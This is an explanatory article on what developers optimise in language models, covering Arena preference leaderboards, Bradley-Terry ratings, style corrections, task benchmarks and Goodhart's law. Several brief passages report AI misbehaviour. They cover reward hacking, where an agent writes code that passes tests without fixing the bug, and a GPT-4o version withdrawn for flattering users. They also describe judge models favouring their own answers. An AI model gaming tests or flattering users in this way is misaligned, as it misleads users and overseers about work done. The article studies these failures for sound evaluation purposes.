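# Choosing what to optimise in language models: preference rankings, task benchmarks and user value

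## What developers optimise for, and the two kinds of score they use

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. Companies and research institutes turn these models into products such as chatbots like ChatGPT and agents, which work through many steps using tools such as a command line, files or a web browser. Developers replace the models every few months, and each time they need a way to tell whether the new one is better for its users.

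Developers cannot directly measure how useful a model is to the people who use it. They rarely learn whether its advice was sound or whether a summary saved anyone time. They therefore rely on proxies, which are quantities they can measure in place of one they cannot. A score becomes an optimisation target when a developer tries to raise it, either by training a model or by choosing between versions of it. The two main kinds of score are rankings built from people's votes between pairs of answers and benchmarks that check whether a model completed a task.

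### Where a score enters development

Developers use test scores to decide which text to train a model on. They usually train several small, cheap models on different mixtures of text, test them all, and train the big model on the mixture that did best. The Allen Institute for AI, which documents its Olmo models unusually fully, describes a way to calculate the best mixture in *Olmix* (2026). The method is to train small models on a sample of mixtures, fit a curve for each test task that predicts the score from the mixture, and use the curves to solve for the best mixture.

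However, many small models do no better than chance on maths or programming questions, so counting correct answers can't distinguish between them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a proxy for the benchmark score, which is itself a proxy. It measures the probability a small model assigns to the correct answer, which can rise well before the model starts getting answers right.

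Seemingly minor scoring choices can also change how models rank. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared six Norwegian models that differed only in their training text, scoring them on the same benchmark tasks in two ways. One difference between the methods was whether the prompt listed the possible answers with letters beside them. The two rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.6 (−1 would be a complete reversal), and the text collection that ranked first under one method ranked last under the other.

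After learning from general text, a model goes through post-training, which shapes how it behaves towards users and where scores can serve as rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers, then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals and their weights shape the model's behaviour. Some rewards come from automatic checks, for instance of maths results or code. For open conversation, where such checks are not possible, Ettinger and colleagues used another language model as the judge. A developer can also train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its predictions in place of human votes during training.

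A training run produces several saved versions, or checkpoints, and the developer has to choose one. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats this as a decision on limited information, since the developer has a limited number of examples for comparing them. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, the team ran the first stage of post-training with four different settings, shortlisted candidates by benchmark score, tried informal "vibe-test" questions on them, and then merged two. Evaluation took between 10 and 20% of the computing budget while the team was developing its post-training recipe. Preference votes can also inform the choice. By April 2025, LMArena (2025), which runs the largest public preference leaderboard, now called Arena, had hosted more than 300 evaluations of models before their release.

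Developers also use scores to help decide whether to release a model. OpenAI runs fixed test sets, has experienced staff spend time with the model, and checks safety. It then gives the model to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the old model. In April 2025, good results from such a trial outweighed the unease of some expert testers, and OpenAI launched a version of GPT-4o. It withdrew that version within days because the model flattered users. A bad score does not always stop a launch either. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 recorded that some responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm were worse than before. Anthropic dealt with most of the problem by changing the standing instructions its chatbot receives, and deferred the fix in training to later models.

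### What a score would have to capture

User value is the benefit a person gets from using a model, whether or not they notice it at once. It has at least four parts. Suppose a freelance translator asks a chatbot whether she can deduct the cost of her home office, and has it draft the claim. She may like the answer when she reads it. The answer may be true under the tax rules where she lives. The chatbot may complete the task by producing a full form that the tax office accepts. And she may be better off later, because she gets money back, faces no penalty two years on, and perhaps understands the rule for next time.

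An answer can easily please a user without being correct, or be correct without being useful. For example, a user with a tax form due on Friday may like a confident, friendly answer that is wrong, but it doesn't help her. A correct lecture on tax law that leaves the form blank doesn't help her meet the deadline either.

OpenAI says that when it sets rewards, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The list is open-ended, but it does not explicitly mention whether users are better off later. Safety is partly a separate concern, since it also protects people other than the user. OpenAI says it treats its test sets as a proxy for usefulness.

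Every score available to developers covers some of the four parts and leaves out others. A vote records what the voter liked, and reflects truth only as far as the voter can judge it. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a review of earlier studies that evaluation by preference favours answers that seem helpful and puts only weak pressure on models to be factually correct. An automatic test comes closest to measuring whether the job was done, as the test's writer defined it. Neither score is taken late enough to show whether the user ends up better off.

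### A vote and a test

One kind of score comes from users' votes. For example, a visitor to the website Arena might ask for an email turning down a supplier's offer and see two drafts side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. One is short and rather blunt, and the other is warmer and twice as long. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, the visitor then presses one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad) and only afterwards sees which models wrote the drafts. This is a pairwise vote. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns many such votes into one strength score per model, and the resulting ranking is a preference leaderboard. The visitor votes before anyone has sent the email, and the vote still counts if the winning draft gets the contract date wrong.

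A task benchmark is a collection of tasks with a rule for deciding what counts as completed. For example, an agent might receive the code of a calendar program and a complaint that meetings set for 29 February disappear. It searches the files, edits a few of them and hands back the change. Software then runs tests that the agent never had access to. Some of them failed before the change and must now pass, while others check that the rest of the calendar still works. If they all pass, the task counts as solved. Nobody needs to read the change to score it, and the people who maintain the calendar might well reject a change that passes. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks of this sort, built from real bug reports and feature requests.

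| | Pairwise vote | Task benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A person, usually without knowing which models wrote the answers | Software, often running tests that people wrote beforehand |
| What they judge | Two answers to one prompt, against each other | The result of a task, against a fixed rule |
| When | On reading, usually before anyone has used the answer | When the agent has finished, before anyone has used the work |
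| At what cost | A person's attention for every vote, and many votes per model | A lot of work once to build the tasks, then computing time or fees for every run |

Task benchmarks and preference rankings are expensive in different ways. Jimenez and colleagues filtered about 90,000 proposed code changes down to 2,294 tasks, then also released a subset of 300 because running a model on the full set was slow and expensive. Preference rankings need new votes for each new model, so the expense of collecting them recurs.

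The two kinds of score can also rank versions of a model differently. Ettinger and colleagues kept training their largest reasoning model after its first release, from 750 steps of reinforcement learning to 2,300. Its score rose by 20 points on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, and by 4 or more on competition maths tests. Its score fell by 5 points on AlpacaEval, in which a language model chooses between answers much as a voter would. Repeat runs of AlpacaEval typically differ by a little over one point, so the drop is probably real. The team released the longer-trained model as its new flagship, but a developer who cared mostly about conversation could reasonably have kept the old one.

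Both kinds of score took their present form in 2023. That spring, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) at LMSYS, a group drawn from several universities, published a first leaderboard in *Chatbot Arena*, based on a week of anonymous contests between chatbots. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted 240,000 votes the following March, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total above 3 million a year later. By June 2026 Arena reported more than 82 million votes. It had become a company with an annualised run rate of $100 million, and model developers were among the customers for its evaluation service. The task benchmark SWE-bench came out in October 2023, when the best model tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Much of the attention then moved to agents. Arena opened a board for agentic coding in November 2025, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* for October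 2026 lists new models added to an Agent Arena as well as to boards for text, search and web development. Developers now pitch their best models in the same terms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for example, offers the model for the hardest "knowledge work and coding problems".

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about artificial agents, discusses this remark. In other words, a measure tends to become less reliable when it is used as a target. With language models, this happens in two main ways. Developers may choose the version whose score was most inflated by luck, or they may train a model in a way that raises its score by exploiting the measure's flaws.

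Every score depends partly on quality and partly on chance, so a developer who scores many versions and keeps the best will tend to keep one whose score was raised by luck. Ettinger and colleagues measured how much scores vary when the same model is tested again: about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and about 0.25 on a set of maths problems. With normally distributed noise of that size, the highest scorer among ten equally good checkpoints, each tested once on GPQA, would on average score about 2.3 points above its true level. Developers may test even more versions. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, pointed out that Meta tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before it released Llama 4.

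The arithmetic is simple if the measured score M is the true quality G plus an independent error ξ that averages zero. When both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of a version that scored m is

E[G | M = m] = μ + (m − μ) · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)),

where μ is the average quality of all the versions. If quality and error vary equally, half of any measured lead is real. The developer is in for a disappointment, but the highest scorer is still the best bet. That reassurance depends on the errors being well behaved. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality (a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal), then among the top scorers a higher score goes with lower quality.

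Training can push a model towards a flaw in its score without any luck. If voters tend to prefer longer and warmer emails regardless of content, a model rewarded by their votes will learn to write longer and warmer emails. An agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to write code that passes them without fixing the bug, a form of reward hacking. In the terms of *Embedded Agency*, optimisation has pushed the system outside the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated.

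Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human votes were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let one large reward model play the part of the public and called its score "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then optimised a language model against those imitations. One method was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, has the model write n answers and keeps the one that the imitation scores highest. With both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the imitation's score went on improving. For best-of-n the gold score followed

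R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the imitation. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond d = α/β the answers are worse than if nobody had optimised anything. Larger imitations, and imitations trained on more comparisons, held up better.

Because the gold standard was itself a model, the experiment shows the shape of the curve but not its size for real users. It also shows that normally distributed luck cannot fully explain the result, since the gold score would then have kept rising, only more slowly than the imitation's. Best-of-n does not change the model, so selecting from enough candidates can exploit a measure's flaws even without further training.

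A lucky winner and a flawed measure need different remedies. Scoring the winner again on fresh questions shows whether it was lucky. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* does this by fixing each choice of checkpoint before testing it on separate items. Fresh questions of the same kind do not reveal a flaw in the measure, because they share it. To find the flaw, a developer needs a measure that goes wrong in some other way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends checking a model trained on a reward model against human judgements kept out of its training, and against prompts written to make it fail.

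## How pairwise votes become a ranking

One vote on Arena is weak evidence about either model. It covers a single prompt, and most voters cast only a few votes. Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people. Arena filters the votes, fits a statistical model to those that remain, and sorts the language models by their estimated strengths. Each step involves choices that can change a model's rank.

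### From a prompt to a counted vote

When a visitor submits a prompt, Arena picks two models to answer it. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that chose each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about that pair's win rate. Under Arena's current policy, described in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every public model typically has the same chance of appearing, with some adjustments. At least one model in each pair must be public, but the other can be an unreleased model that a developer is testing under an anonymous label.

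The visitor can vote straight away or keep chatting with both models first. Conversations in the early data averaged 1.3 turns. Some visitors try to get round the anonymity by asking the models who they are. Arena uses a language model to find votes from these conversations, which make up less than 4% of the total, and discards them. It also limits how many votes it keeps on the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Since September 2025 it has excluded people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. Chiang and colleagues proposed identifying such people by comparing each of their votes with other people's votes on the same two models, and testing whether the whole series is too unusual to be chance.

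### The Bradley-Terry model

Arena reports each model's Bradley-Terry strength as a rating. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, the probability that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two models with the same rating each win half of the votes between them. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%, or 10-to-1 odds. These win rates depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change them.

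The formula also predicts results between models that voters have never compared directly. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their votes, and B beats C in 60% of theirs. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case, and the formula multiplies odds along a chain, so A should beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. This lets Arena rank hundreds of models without collecting many votes on every pair. Multiplying odds this way is a strong assumption, but it can be tested on pairs that do have direct votes.

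To find the ratings, a computer searches for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. For vote number t, let p_t be the probability that the formula gives to a win for the first model. Let y_t be 1 if that model won, 0 if it lost and ½ for a tie. The fit maximises the weighted log-likelihood

ℓ(R) = Σ_t w_t [ y_t log p_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − p_t) ].

An upset adds a larger penalty than a vote that goes the way the ratings predict, and the best ratings have the lowest total penalty. Arena's first leaderboard used Elo ratings, which come from chess and change after every game, so the order of the votes affected the result. The Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter. Many news reports still call the scores Elo ratings.

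The weights w_t deal with uneven sampling. Because the formula is only approximately right, a model's rating depends partly on which opponents it has met, and a model that has mostly met opponents it does unusually well against can be rated too high. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) compared several ranking methods and found that Bradley-Terry rankings could be accurate, but only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise a new model could look stronger than it was. In July 2025 Arena improved its weighting, so that a vote on a rare pairing now counts for more than a vote on a common one. This makes the ratings fairer to models with few votes but noisier, because a few heavily weighted votes have more influence. LMArena, as the company was then called, later published the code for the whole calculation, so outsiders can rerun it on the votes it has released.

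### What a 24-point lead means

*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives Arena's ratings for 16–22 November 2026. Some of the Text Arena ratings are below, with the share of votes the formula predicts the leader would win against each model, counting a tie as half a win.

| Rank | Model | Rating, with 95% interval | Votes | Leader's predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
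| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 | |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 52.0% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 | 53.4% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 | 53.7% |
| 30 | GLM 5.3 (Max) | 1482 ± 5 | 34,708 | 56.4% |

First place led seventh by 24 points, so the formula gives the leader an expected 1/(1 + 10^(−24/400)), or about 53%, of the votes between them. Even the model in 30th place would win about 44% of votes against the leader. A developer that moved from seventh to first could advertise a higher rank, but most people comparing the two models on a few prompts would struggle to notice the difference.

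The intervals show how far chance could have moved the ratings. Until July 2025 Arena calculated them by repeatedly refitting the ratings to thousands of votes drawn at random from the full set and measuring how much the ratings varied. It now gets almost the same intervals from a formula. Their width depends mainly on the number of votes, and halving it takes four times as many. If every vote were decisive and against an evenly matched opponent of known strength, the half-width would be about 681/√n points for n votes. For the leader's 4,262 votes that is 10.4, close to the published 10. Arena's policy is to list a model once its rating stabilises, after at least 1,000 votes. At that minimum the half-width would be about 22 points, nearly the whole gap between first and seventh.

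Since November 2025 Arena has also published a rank spread, which gives the best and worst ranks consistent with the models' intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Claude Fable 5.2's interval ran from 1494 to 1512, and only the top two models had intervals entirely above that, so its best possible rank was third. The leader's interval overlapped with those of the next two models, so its first place was also uncertain. The leader was probably better than the seventh-placed model. The gap between them was 24 ± 13 points if their errors are treated as independent, which corresponds to a win rate between about 51.5% and 55.4% for the leader.

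Differences this small take a lot of votes to confirm. Suppose a developer wants to tell a 52% win rate, the leader's predicted rate against third place, from an even 50%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of decisive votes between the two models that it needs is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / 0.02]² ≈ 4,900.

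This is more votes than the leader had received against all its opponents combined. Votes against other opponents also help, but each one helps less. If the two models were never compared directly, each would need nearly 10,000 votes. Separating first place from second, with a win rate of 51%, would take about 19,000 direct votes.

Many comparisons between models are much easier than this. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median margin was 32 percentage points from even, which 26 votes are enough to detect. But 17.6% of the pairs lay within 10 points of even. Lee estimates that a 90% chance of detection requires n ≈ 2.63/δ² votes, where δ is the distance from a 50% win rate. If a pilot test of 50 votes gave a 56% win rate, the full test would therefore need about 730 votes. At 52%, it would need nearly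 6,600. Lee also proved that when the difference between two models is spread evenly over many kinds of prompt, no way of distributing the votes among prompts can make up for having too few.

Lee argues that a fixed set of carefully chosen questions makes differences easier to detect because it reduces variation between prompts. The evidence is mixed. On MT-Bench, a small benchmark of this kind, variation between prompts was lower by a factor of 1.5. But the hardest tenth of its comparisons had margins of 4.7 points or less, compared with 8.2 on Arena, so they would need more votes. These figures also depend on which models each dataset compares. Either way, Lee is right that a test that finds no significant difference between two versions may have had too few votes.

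### Corrections added to the fit

More votes don't help if something other than the quality of the answers is swaying them. If voters tend to pick the longer answer, for example, the plain fit will overrate a model that writes at length. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced style control to deal with this. They added four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry fit: length, and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The logarithm of the odds that A beats B becomes

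log-odds(A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Here β_A and β_B are the models' strengths, each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature, which is the same for all models. The differences are relative. For length, z is based on (length_A − length_B)/(length_A + length_B), so answers of 500 and 520 words count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 words do not. The fit can separate strength from style because the same model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. It estimates all the strengths and effects together, and Arena ranks the models by their strengths alone.

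If a typical difference in length added 0.2 to the log-odds of winning, two equally strong models would split their votes 55 to 45 in favour of the one with longer answers. A model that always had this advantage would gain about 35 points in the plain fit, which is more than the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026. When Li and colleagues applied the correction to real votes, length had by far the largest effect of the four features, and several well-known models changed rank.

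However, style control corrects for length whether the extra words are padding or useful detail. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and the correction then removes credit that the model earned. Li and colleagues acknowledged this problem and hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly. The correction also covers only the features on its list. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended it to emojis and emotional tone after newer models began to write more expressively. A rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), also corrects for loading time. The right list can depend on the task. When Arena noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers differently, it made the fit without style control the default again for its search board.

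Arena added two more terms in May 2026, after changing how it collects some votes. Since March it had been turning 10% of ordinary chat sessions into contests partway through, with two randomly chosen models answering the user's next message. More of these contests involve long or hard prompts and code. The votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Perhaps those models continue in a manner the user is already used to.

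Each new term works like a style feature. One adds a constant, estimated in the fit, to the log-odds of the left-hand model in these contests. The other does the same for a model from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier turns. Without the second term, a company whose models people often choose to chat with would gain a small advantage in the ranking from that popularity. Arena applies both terms to its text, image-understanding, search and document boards. In July 2026 it launched a separate ranking for factual accuracy, which voters often can't judge.

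### Predicted votes for new models

A new model has no votes, and collecting enough of them takes days. Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval on 30 July to fill the gap with predictions. It relies on a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. Arena describes four steps:

1. Take a real prompt and the two answers that models gave to it on the site.
2. Replace one of those answers with an answer from the new model.
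3. Score both answers with the reward model, and convert the difference into a probability that a person would prefer the new model's answer. This probability serves as a partial vote, such as 0.7 of a win.
4. Add these votes to the human votes on other models, and run the usual fit.

A ranking then takes less than an hour. Arena labels the scores as AutoEval and updates them when enough people have voted.

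To test the system, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate models released afterwards. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation above 0.98. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two more than 90% of the time when their real ratings differed by over 10 points, and every time when the gap was over 15. That is accurate enough to place a new model roughly, but not to decide which model ranks first, since the top two were 7 points apart in November. A reward model trained on votes seems to be a better judge than a general-purpose language model. Arena's reward model predicted people's choices 8–10% more accurately than leading language models did, and Arena (2026) reported in September that language models used as judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did.

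AutoEval is a proxy for votes, which are themselves a proxy for user value. Arena suggests using it to shortlist promising models from a large pool before a full evaluation. Selection of this kind eventually lowered the gold score in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment. Arena's test shows that AutoEval rates ordinary new releases accurately, but it could be less accurate for a model that a developer picked from many candidates for its high AutoEval score.

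### Similar models break the formula

The Bradley-Terry formula implies that odds multiply along a chain, and votes between related models don't quite follow this rule. Economists and psychologists have long known of similar failures in other choices. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is available. In the standard counterexample, half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus. Adding an identical blue bus should split the bus passengers between the two buses and leave the number of drivers unchanged, but Luce's axiom implies that some drivers would switch to the bus. Similarity can also affect choices between just two options. People compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so the better one may win more often than its general appeal would suggest.

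Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this effect in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from the same generation, two other models from one company, or unrelated. They then fitted

log-odds(A beats B) = k(s_A − s_B),

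where s is a model's strength and k is a multiplier for each kind of pair, set to 1 for unrelated models. If the Bradley-Terry model were right, k would be 1 for every kind.

With ties left out, the multipliers were 1.37 for versions, 1.26 for sizes and 1.12 for other models from the same company. All three 95% intervals lay above 1. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of nearly 7,800 decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against shared opponents. Related models also tied more often, in 43–44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated ones. People were therefore more likely to see no difference between related models, but when they did choose one, they were unusually consistent about which was better.

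The size of the effect depends on how the fit treats ties. When Bakshi and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each side, as Arena does, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025 also gave multipliers above 1, between 1.15 and 1.24 when ties were left out, but it was too small to establish each one separately. The distortion is tiny for models with nearly equal ratings. Even a multiplier of 1.37 would raise the predicted win rate for a 7-point lead only from 51.0% to 51.4%.

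The problem barely affects the ranking, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. A correction with six extra parameters moved models by 2.2 points on average and none by more than 8. The problem matters more to a developer deciding whether a new version of a model beats the old one, because the predicted odds for such pairs are too close to even. Votes directly between the two versions avoid this. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 such votes gave the win rate to within 3 percentage points. An estimate from votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 percentage points off, however many votes they added.

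Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't test what happens when a third option appears. To test this, Bakshi and colleagues asked four language models to choose between two or three answers to 200 Arena prompts, collecting 138,400 judgements. When the third answer came from a sibling of model A instead of an unrelated model, the odds of choosing an outsider over A were about 10% higher, because the sibling took votes mostly from A. When the comparison stayed within a single prompt, the shift was only about 3% and could have been zero. Part of the effect may therefore arise because siblings do well on the same prompts, rather than from how judges compare similar answers. Because the judges were language models, the experiment is weaker evidence about people than the 1.8 million votes.

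### How few votes can change the order

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) examines how many votes someone would have to change to reorder a ranking. Its method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, without refitting the ratings each time. It then drops, reverses or adds the most influential votes one after another, and refits the ratings at the end to check the result. The paper applies this method to five datasets of AI model comparisons and two of sports results.

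In a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, reversing 3 votes was enough to change first place. Dropping 5 votes or adding 9 was also enough. In a set of 10,501 Arena votes on web development, it took 12 reversals. MT-Bench was more robust, requiring 46 reversals, or 1.4% of its 3,355 votes. The problem is not limited to language models or their voters, since reversing 15 of nearly 110,000 results changed the top team in a basketball ranking.

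These are worst cases, in which someone who knows all the data picks the votes that matter most. The order barely moved when Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed votes at random. When a result depends on 3 votes, it is mostly because the top two models were almost tied. For a rough comparison, reversing one of the leader's 4,262 votes in the November 2026 table would lower its score by about 0.16 points, so about 43 well-chosen reversals would erase its 7-point lead over second place. The intervals already show that those two could be in the opposite order.

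A stricter test counts a change in ranking only if the lower-ranked model moves so far ahead that the two models' intervals no longer overlap. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place in the Arena data, this took 12 reversals instead of 1. Across the datasets, it took about 13 times as many vote changes on average, and in several cases no set of changes within the limit of 5% of the votes was enough. The intervals are approximate and leave out some sources of noise, so the real number may be higher. Even so, a few dozen votes is not many for someone who wants to cheat, so Arena has good reason to look for suspicious voters.

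Removing a whole model had larger effects. Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the same Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one of them by 10 places, and the top ten changed too. This matters because Arena regularly retires old models, but the experiment discarded votes that Arena would keep. Arena still uses votes involving retired models to rate the others.

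### When users want different things

Even when ratings accurately measure each model's appeal to Arena's voters as a whole, two very different groups of voters can produce exactly the same ratings. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an example of six models, a to f. In the first group, 60% of people rank the models from a down to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second group, tastes are more mixed, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. In both groups, the model earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes in every pair, so the Bradley-Terry fit produces the same ratings, with a first and f last.

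Suppose people try only the top three models. Everyone in the second group finds a favourite, but 40% of the first group see the three models they like least, and their favourite is ranked last. If the models differ in tone, for example, a developer that copies the first group's top-ranked models will raise its rating while making its product worse for 40% of users.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a fairness condition called local stability. A list of k models is locally stable if there is no model left off it that more than 1/k of users prefer to every model on it. The first group's top three fails because 40% of people, more than the one-third limit, prefer f to all three. Their alternative method builds the list in rounds, each time adding models that suit people the earlier choices served badly. In experiments partly based on Arena data, the standard ranking sometimes violated the condition,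 and the new method did much better.

The method would be hard to use on Arena as it stands. Each person would need to make a number of comparisons roughly proportional to the length of the list, and the average voter in the early data had made fewer than three. The mathematical guarantee is also loose: for a list of k models, it limits the share of people who prefer some outside model to about 16/k, which is no limit for a list of 16 or fewer. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments, which also assume that each person has one consistent order of preference.

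In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 Arena voters who had each cast at least 25 votes, and compared them with the overall ranking. The average correlation was only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry ratings, about what random orderings would give, but 0.43 with Elo ratings calculated from the same votes. They take this as strong evidence that the overall ranking fails most individuals.

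Noise could explain much of it, though. These voters submitted 59 different prompts on average and the data covered 20 models, so each model came up only about six times per person. By the rule of thumb above, that leaves a 95% interval of about ±280 points on every personal rating. Two people with identical tastes could easily get unrelated rankings. The two methods also produced very different results from the same votes, which suggests that the result depends heavily on how each handles sparse data. People surely differ in what they want from a model, but this study can't show by how much.

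Arena addresses disagreement among voters by splitting their votes by type of prompt, with separate rankings for fields such as medicine, law and software. This helps when people disagree because they have different tasks, but not when two doctors want different things from the same answer. It also makes each ranking less precise, because each uses fewer votes. When Arena introduced a ranking for expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% of all prompts qualified. At that rate, a model with 4,262 votes overall would have about 230 in the expert ranking, and the interval around its score would widen from about ±10 points to about ±45.

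## What a user's vote rewards and what it misses

People prefer one answer to another for many qualities, and a vote combines them all. Some, such as accuracy and clarity, are good evidence of user value, but others are not. A developer who optimises for votes will get more of both kinds of quality.

### The case for votes

Arena users write their own prompts, so their votes cover requests that a benchmark designer might never think to include. Jung and colleagues sorted about 135,000 Arena prompts from April to July 2025 into 400 topics, ranging from game development to cooking and relationships. Nobody has to write an answer key either, so users can compare responses to requests that have no correct answer, such as two poems or two drafts of an awkward email.

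The steady supply of new prompts also makes it hard for a model to memorise answers. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 contests from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts differed significantly from every prompt on earlier days, and the repeats were largely greetings. Developers can still train a model to use the general style that voters like.

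Tone and clarity are valuable too, though an automatic test would usually miss them. A tactful email is more likely than a blunt one to maintain a good relationship with a supplier, and a clear explanation takes less time to read.

Voters also respond to accuracy. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a model of people's choices to 115,396 English-language Arena votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025. They estimated how much accuracy, length, formatting and tone each affected the vote, using a language model to score every answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy had the largest effect. An average voter would choose an answer scored 7 over an otherwise similar one scored 3 about 73% of the time.

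### Length, formatting and tone

In August 2024, Li and colleagues introduced style control in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, which showed the effect of style on the rankings. The coefficient for length was 0.249, so a model whose answers were always longer by a typical amount would gain about 43 rating points. Lists, headings and bold text had coefficients of about 0.03 or less. When the fit left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

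The table gives some models' overall ranks before and after each correction. Tied models share a rank.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before the correction for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Afterwards they ranked 7 and 14 places below it, respectively. The top model stayed first under every correction, so votes depended on much more than style.

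In Arena's April 2025 study of emotional tone, Chen and colleagues used a language model to label answers from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of contests against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Even very negative answers narrowly beat neutral ones, perhaps because some people ask a chatbot to mock the user. When the ranking was corrected for tone and emojis as well as formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

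Fradkin and colleagues found that, with judged accuracy held constant, an average voter preferred an answer one standard deviation longer 60% of the time. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain why people prefer longer answers. Some of the extra length may still have been useful, since an accurate answer can be incomplete.

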